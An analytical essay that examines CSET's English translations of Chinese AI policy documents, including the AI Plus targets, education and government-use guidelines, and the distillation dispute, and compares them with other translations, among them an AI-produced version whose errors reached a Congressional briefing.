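The targets for the AI industry's size now look modest. In January 2026, the city of Beijing aimed to grow its core AI industry beyond 1 trillion yuan (about $143 billion) within two years, which was the 2030 target for the whole country, according to Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026). The industry has grown quickly, but officials may also count more businesses as "core" AI than they did in 2017.

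### From university courses to "AI Plus"

The Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) is the first of the follow-up plans discussed here. It uses the same three deadlines and calls for universities to be the main force behind the 2030 goal. They should open AI schools and institutes, write textbooks and combine AI with subjects such as law and biology. The ministry has real power over universities, but much of the plan only "encourages" or "supports" action, which leaves many decisions to each university.

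By 2022 the emphasis had moved to finding uses for AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation* (2022), issued with five other central bodies, focuses on "scenarios", meaning real settings where companies can try out their AI products. Examples range from port transport and medical imaging to rubber tapping. The document calls on local governments to publish lists of these scenarios regularly and to lower companies' computing costs, for instance with vouchers. The ministries describe this as a shift from offering companies policies and projects to offering them "opportunities". The document's goals are not numerical.

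The State Council set numerical targets for AI in August 2025, in opinions addressed to every province and ministry. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus", covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It calls for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 percent by 2027 and an "adoption rate" of over 90 percent by 2030. It also calls for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

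These percentages are hard to interpret because the State Council does not say what they are percentages of. They could refer to people, companies or devices sold. The devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars and wearables, so people replacing old phones as usual could bring China much of the way to 70 percent. The text does not support the claim that "70 percent of the Chinese economy will use AI by 2027."

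Under the opinions, universities should count open-source contributions toward students' credits and consider them in judging faculty. Companies may use stock options to keep talent, and the state should provide "patient" capital for long-term investment. The State Council also wants AI to create jobs and calls for assessments of the risk to employment.

The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform had published its own plan, the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), thirteen months earlier. It cited national "AI+" plans, which shows that a city can act on a national slogan before the State Council sets targets. The city's plan is much more concrete than the national text. By the end of 2025, the city wanted three to five advanced foundation models under Chinese control, 100 "excellent" models for particular industries and 1,000 "success stories".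 It offered up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) for a major project and named the office responsible for each task. For example, it made the city's internet regulator and police responsible for a model to review online content automatically, which in practice includes censorship.

National opinions on manufacturing that CSET has translated call for similar numbers, with three to five general-purpose models used deeply in manufacturing, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets and 500 typical uses. Such round figures give officials something to report and are unlikely to be forecasts. Officials also have some freedom to decide what counts as a "success story" or a "high-level" agent.

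### AI in schools and government offices

CSET published three translations in July 2026 that show how ministries are applying these policies to schools and the state itself.

The Ministry of Education's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024) aims to make AI education "basically universal" by 2030. The youngest children should experience AI, older primary and junior high pupils should understand and apply it, and senior high students should make things with it. Local governments have to find more money for courses, equipment and teacher training, so poorer areas will probably progress more slowly, although the ministry asks for extra support for rural schools.

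This notice is older than the AI Plus opinions. The Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued with four other central bodies, carries out the opinions. It would make AI a basic course in universities, add AI to teacher qualification exams and build digital records for students. It also calls for AI models for "ideological and political education". CSET says in its introduction that the plan would improve "classroom surveillance of teachers and students". That reading is reasonable, but "surveillance" is CSET's word, and the plan more mildly describes analyzing "classroom teaching behavior" and using monitoring data to give early warning of campus safety risks.

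The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written with the national planning agency, suggest 13 uses of AI in government. These include answering the public's questions, drafting documents, analyzing camera and drone footage, helping with law enforcement and predicting disasters. The models may only support staff, and departments must warn users about the models' limits, label the output and take measures against false answers.

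For common tasks, departments should buy only models filed with the internet regulator, so the filing a company needs for a public chatbot is also a condition for selling to much of the government. Counties should in principle use the models of the government above them rather than build their own. The agencies worry about waste and "digital formalism", or adopting technology for show. Their text uses "shall" often, but they call it a "basic reference", which gives it less force than a ministry rule.

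### Chips and computing centers

The AI Plus opinions commit the state to supporting "breakthrough innovation" in chips and the software they need. The passage gives no budget, production target or date. It has authority because it comes from the State Council, and ministries and provinces are expected to turn it into funding, but on its own it isn't enough to judge how fast China will catch up. The aim goes back to at least 2017, when the State Council was already complaining about the lack of high-end chips, years before the United States restricted their export. CSET has also translated a government plan for the whole electronics industry, which is meant to protect China's export markets while making its supply chains more secure.

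The State Council wants very large computing clusters, a national network that connects computing resources, and better use of "East-West Compute Transfer". This program builds data centers in western China, where land and electricity are relatively cheap, to serve the crowded east coast. Under the guidelines on government AI, departments should use the program and the national network when they plan their own computing. Both documents focus more on coordination than on total capacity, which suggests that Beijing sees scattered, underused computing power as part of the problem.

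### Foreign talent and foreign models

CSET's translations on recruitment are mostly application guides and notices, and they show how the programs work. A guide by CSET (2023) covers nine texts from 2011 to 2020. One is the Ministry of Science and Technology's 2019 notice on its "High-End Foreign Expert Recruitment Plan", which seeks scientists, professors and entrepreneurs. A Chinese company, university or research institute has to apply for the person it wants to hire, since foreigners cannot apply themselves.

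Another is the 2019 guide to the talent programs of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a huge state research institution. The academy mainly seeks fairly young scientists, some of them in defense-related fields, and some programs accept foreigners who will work there only part-time. The ministry and the academy were describing their own programs, so the texts are reliable on eligibility and what the programs offered, but they do not show how many people came. All nine texts date from before the pandemic disrupted travel, and the programs may have changed since.

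A more recent dispute concerns distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials accused it of distilling leading U.S. models and threatened sanctions. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) was China's first direct response. Murphy translated it himself, and CSET dated the English version the same day, July 27.

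The ministry says the accusations that Chinese companies distilled American models lack evidence and legal support, that U.S. companies have distilled Chinese models, and that large American companies consider distillation a common technique. It never explicitly says that no Chinese company distilled American models, so its statement is slightly more careful than CSET's introduction, which says the ministry "flatly rejects the notion."

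The ministry also published an English version, *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. It is close in meaning to CSET's, but in CSET's translation the United States uses "baseless excuses to smear" Chinese companies, while in the ministry's it is "stigmatizing" them on "fabricated grounds".

The statement is a good source for the government's position but not for what Moonshot did. The Associated Press (2026) reported in September that three U.S. agencies had named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in an advisory on distillation and said the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. The ministry again called the claims groundless and said distillation was common practice.

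### Military-civil fusion and the PLA

Military-civil fusion was part of civilian AI planning from early on. In its 2017 plan, the State Council asks for technology to move in both directions between military and civilian research. New America's translators call this policy "civil-military integration". A year later the Ministry of Education made it one of four basic principles for AI in universities. The principle carries weight because the ministry has authority over universities, but it sets no quota or deadline. It is evidence that universities had instructions to share AI research with the military, but it doesn't show whether a particular laboratory did so.

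The 2017 plan mentioned defense repeatedly, but defense is not one of the six fields in the AI Plus opinions. The Party's 2025 Proposal still lists "intelligentization" among the military's tasks, so the omission probably reflects a division of labor more than a loss of interest.

The CSET translation closest to a military source seems to be a document from the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, which oversees the defense industry. CSET says the document identifies several emerging technologies of interest to the military. Such a document can show what the state may want to develop, but not how the armed forces would fight.

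Other translators are more useful for ideas about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI and autonomous weapons play a central part. In April 2024 the U.S. Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute published a translation of Zhao and Su's *Dominating the Battlefield* (2024), on the advantages of unmanned forces. The article comes from a *People's Navy* series that explained to naval personnel Xi Jinping's call to develop such forces faster. Xi's call carries authority, but an article explaining it could not commit the navy to buying or deploying anything.

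Analysts disagree about how settled this thinking is. Mayer (2025) argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from China's National Defense University, made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. But Bassler and Noon (2021) wrote in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA had not adopted a definition of intelligentization, "let alone a formal plan", and that the theorists' writings were not authoritative. Both accounts can be right, since a university can teach officers a concept before the high command has decided how to carry it out.

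## How do analysts use the translations, and when is another version better?

Analysts mostly cite CSET's translations to show what the Chinese government wants, often in a single footnote. In the cases below, the translated text usually supports part of the claim. The unsupported part is a motive, a label or a denial that the analyst has added.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Chan said the policymakers wanted to use AI to improve many industries and services, and linked to DigiChina's copy of the 2017 AI plan and CSET's translation of the AI Plus opinions.

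The translation easily supports the second half of that claim. China's State Council tells officials to put AI to work in six fields. Its opinions don't mention AGI, but an omission from a policy about adoption is weak evidence about research goals. The opinions also go beyond adoption, calling for "multi-path technology exploration" and new model architectures.

Other documents are evidence against such a flat denial. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) points out that the 2017 plan, one of the two Chan cites, lists "general artificial intelligence" models and theory as research subjects. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Paul Triolo notes that the five-year plan, which China published a month before Chan testified, calls for exploring the development of AGI.

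The dispute depends partly on how one translates 通用人工智能, which translators render as both "general AI" and "AGI". Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, argues that Chinese documents use the term for broadly capable AI and don't equate it with human intelligence. If that is right, neither the 2017 plan nor the new one proves that Beijing wants what American laboratories call AGI. The documents give much stronger support to Chan's more careful claim, later in the same testimony, that Chinese policymakers and companies are "more focused" on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products.

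Luong's own paper, written for a commission that advises Congress on China, has a smaller problem. Luong writes that China is integrating AI across its economy under the heading of "general AI", and cites the first two pages of CSET's AI Plus translation and two other works in a single footnote. Those pages support the claim about integration but don't contain the term "general AI", which probably comes from one of the other works, a 2022 CSET study of Chinese research on general AI. Because of the shared footnote, a reader could easily take the term for the State Council's own slogan.

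### Newspaper articles as evidence

CSET also uses its translations in its own research. *Chokepoints* (2022) draws on 35 articles that *Science and Technology Daily*, a government-run newspaper, published in 2018. Each covers a technology that China imported. The technologies listed in CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* range from photolithography machines and microchips to milling cutters and high-end bearing steel.

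The newspaper's articles named specific technologies and their suppliers. Chinese leaders often complain that others control "key and core technologies", but rarely give those details.

CSET drew three main conclusions. China's worst dependencies were on one or a few companies in the United States and other democracies. Chinese companies often chose foreign parts because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. And discoveries at Chinese universities frequently failed to become products.

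The articles are good evidence that Chinese reporters and experts believed these things in 2018. A state newspaper is also more credible when it admits weakness than when it boasts. But some of the experts were researchers, who may gain funding if officials think their field is dangerously behind. The evidence was four years old when CSET published it, and American export controls have since changed what China can buy and what it tries to make.

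CSET is careful in places, writing that the articles "assert" that China is making progress on substitutes. The Register, a technology news site, was less careful, telling readers that the series named the technologies "about which Beijing is most worried". Although the government runs the newspaper, the series is not a government list of priorities. CSET made this mistake easy by calling the technologies "China's Self-Identified" dependencies in its subtitle.

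### Comparing one plan with the next

Murphy, CSET's translation manager, contributed to the DigiChina collection. He observes that the 14th Five-Year Plan had a single call to strengthen companies as the main innovators, while the 15th gives the idea its own chapter. He concludes that China's leaders are tacitly admitting that the problem is unsolved and "in fact becoming worse". It is fair to infer that the problem is unsolved, since governments seldom promote a goal they have already met, but showing that it is getting worse would require figures on how much Chinese research reaches the market.

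Murphy's comparison is hard to repeat in English. The key phrase in the new plan is 主体地位, which he translates as "mainstay status", EUCLERA as "dominant position" and Sinocism as "principal position". The line he quotes from the older plan has "principal entities". Somebody searching for one of these phrases would miss the others.

*A Kínai Népköztársaság 15. ötéves terve* (Salát, 2026), from Budapest, makes more modest use of CSET's translation of the 14th Five-Year Plan. It cites the translation to show that the plan also set directions up to 2035, which the plan's title alone confirms. For the 15th plan, Salát worked from a non-final Chinese draft because only the Chinese text had been published.

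Some researchers skip translations altogether. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents in their original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. From CSET they used only the AGORA categories, which they adapted to label individual passages. Reading the originals was the right choice for this question, because a translator who picks "safety" over "security" can create an overlap that isn't in the Chinese, or hide one that is.

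### Three versions of one target

Most English readers of the 2023 generative AI measures rely on China Law Translate's version, which *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) also cites. If three reports agree on the wording of an article in the measures, they may have copied the same translation, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the wording is accurate.

The AI Plus opinions from China's State Council are easier to check because several groups translated them independently. Sinocism's bilingual copy gives the Chinese for the best-known target as 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超70%. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* contains a third version, translated in full.

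| Translator | What should exceed 70% by 2027 | Term for the 90% target in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | "penetration rate of new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" | "adoption rate" |
| Sinocism | "penetration rate of applications such as new-generation intelligent terminals and intelligent agents" | "penetration rate" |
| Geopolitechs | "adoption rate of new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" | "adoption rate" |

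The Chinese text uses the same word, 普及率, for both years. CSET's switch from "penetration" to "adoption" wrongly suggests that the State Council will measure something different in 2030.

CSET also leaves out 等应用, which Geopolitechs translates as "and other applications". The character 等 sometimes only closes a list, so CSET may have dropped it on purpose, but it doesn't say so in a note. The omission matters to anyone checking the 70 percent target because, if other applications count, ordinary AI software might count too, making the target easier to reach.

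Geopolitechs gives a fuller version of the sentence, but its commentary predicts that AI tools will become daily necessities for over 70 percent of people in China, a prediction the text doesn't support.

### Which version to use

The strengths of CSET's translations are their footnotes, the Chinese terms in the text and the archived originals. They are a good default for plans and technical standards, which few others translate as carefully. DigiChina offers more commentary. Its collection on the 15th Five-Year Plan includes specialists on computing, law, energy and finance, some of whom disagree about what matters most. DigiChina also hosts a translation of the 2017 AI plan. Its translators finished within twelve days, took responsibility for any errors and asked readers for corrections.

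Concordia AI, the consultancy that led the translation of a rival draft AI law, is more useful for finding documents on AI safety. Siddiqui and colleagues took some of their Chinese government texts from Concordia's 2023 report on the subject. CSIS, a Washington think tank, runs a translation project called Interpret: China. It publishes its criteria for choosing documents, which include whether a text shows the range of debate in China.

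| What the reader needs | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| A new policy on the day it appears | Geopolitechs or Sinocism |
| A plan or technical standard to cite | CSET |
| A binding rule on AI | China Law Translate, or DigiChina for the 2022 algorithm rules |
| Expert commentary on a policy | DigiChina |
| A guide to Chinese documents on AI safety | Concordia AI |
| Arguments among Chinese scholars and officials | Interpret: China |

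### How late the translations are

CSET translated the commerce ministry's statement on distillation the same day it was issued. Longer documents usually take at least a month, and some take years, according to the dates given by CSET and in its guide to technology strategies.

| Document | Published in Chinese | Translated by CSET | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus opinions | August 26, 2025 | September 24, 2025 | 29 days |
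| TC260's basic safety requirements | February 29, 2024 | April 4, 2024 | 35 days |
| 14th Five-Year Plan | March 12, 2021 | May 12, 2021 | 61 days |
| Draft data-annotation standard | April 3, 2024 | October 28, 2025 | About 19 months |
| Made in China 2025 | May 8, 2015 | March 8, 2022 | Nearly seven years |

More recently, CSET took about three months over the "AI + Education" plan by China's Ministry of Education.

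A month's delay in translation matters much more to a journalist than to a historian. Geopolitechs had the AI Plus opinions in English on the night of their release, so the first round of foreign commentary could not have relied on CSET's translation.

The two longest delays have different explanations. CSET did not exist for almost four of the seven years before it translated Made in China 2025. When CSET translated the draft annotation standard, China had already issued the final version, but CSET could not find a public copy. The translation was therefore still useful, but readers need to check the date of the Chinese draft, or they will think China proposed the rules in late 2025.

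### Errors

Most of the errors in CSET's work are small. The introduction to the CCP Central Committee's *Drawing Up the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development* (2025) names the wrong plenum, and the AI Plus translation is missing some words and letters, as in "giving rise new AI-native industry formats". These errors wouldn't mislead anyone about policy, but the omission of "other applications" could, and only a reader who compared versions would notice it.

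These examples don't give an error rate, but they suggest checking CSET's introductions as carefully as its translations. The introductions contain CSET's own claims and are the part busy readers are most likely to quote.

### What CSET chooses, and what China stops publishing

CSET studies security, so it will tend to translate documents that bear on security. Murphy's CIA background adds to the suspicion of bias in the selection. The choice of texts can mislead readers even when every sentence is translated accurately. For example, someone who read only the standards on chatbot content would think Chinese AI policy was mostly about censorship. CSET's guides don't explain the selection beyond calling the translations its "most noteworthy".

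CSET's guide to the safety standards lists bullying and copyright infringement alongside criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, and this framing makes ordinary consumer protection sound like political control.

In CSET's defense, anyone can request a translation through its website, and the catalogue includes plans for schools, farming and health as well as chips and weapons. CSET's choices also don't always favor an alarming picture of China. *Chokepoints* found Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, putting their own profits ahead of Beijing's industrial policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a perfectly coordinated rival. The bias seems to lie more in the subjects CSET covers than in the conclusions it reaches, and readers can correct for this by using other collections.

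Documents that nobody outside China can get are harder to correct for. According to the encyclopedia article *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which cites a Bloomberg News story from May 2023, China began closing some foreign access to public information in response to research by think tanks such as CSET on cooperation between the military and private companies. The evidence for this motive is thin because it comes from one sentence about one news story.

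If the account is right, the restrictions would probably hurt translations of national plans less than other kinds of research. Beijing has good reason to keep publishing its plans, because it needs thousands of local officials to read them, but much less reason to leave military purchasing records open. CSET's 2021 study *Harnessed Lightning* used nearly 350 AI equipment contracts from the armed forces and state-owned defense companies, and would be hard to repeat without such records.

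Technical standards are a clearer case, because CSET has recorded the delays itself. China finalized its main safety standard for generative AI in April 2025 but didn't publicize it until two months later, and the companion standards were still unavailable in December. CSET called this a step backward in transparency, and the delays presumably also affect companies in China that want to follow the rules.

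### What machine translation changes

AI can now translate a document of this length quickly enough for a newsletter to publish all of it. That reduces the advantage of an institute with a translation budget and lets readers see documents that CSET would never choose to translate. But the bilingual 15th Five-Year Plan that Sinocism produced with Claude Cowork has mistakes in its first few pages that are more serious than CSET's typos.

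Some of the AI's wording changes the meaning. The AI added "Long-Term Goals to 2035" to the plan's title, though the phrase is in neither the Chinese title beside it nor EUCLERA's translation. The 14th plan did have 2035 objectives in its title, so the model may have copied the pattern. The AI also translated 百年变局, the slogan about changes unseen in a century, as a "century-long global transformation".

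The Chinese version opens with a warning that the text adopted by the congress and published by Xinhua takes precedence, so the document is not the final plan. The AI translation says the report "shall be based on" the adopted text, which makes it sound final.

The AI's English also omits text, including the opening paragraph of Part One of the plan, which explains why the next five years are critical. That paragraph appears in the Chinese column and in EUCLERA's version. Because the English reads smoothly, readers can't tell from it alone that anything is missing. A reader of Chinese should be able to find the gap by comparing the two columns, although the Chinese column is also missing some characters, including the start of the title.

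This evidence comes from one AI product and a few pages, so it is weak evidence of what a newer model, or the same one with a human editor, could do. Even a reader who doesn't know Chinese could have caught several of the errors by comparing the translation with a second, independent one.

At least one mistake seems to have reached Congress. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which briefs American lawmakers, quoted a long sentence from the plan about threats to the world economy. The quotation matches Sinocism's AI version word for word, and the briefing repeats the erroneous mention of 2035 goals in the plan's title, so the AI version is almost certainly the source.

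The quotation warns of "great-power politics", but the Chinese term is 强权政治, which both CSET and EUCLERA translate as "power politics". Beijing uses that term to accuse other countries of bullying. "Great-power politics" sounds more like rivalry among all the great powers, including China, so a lawmaker reading the briefing would have missed the accusation.
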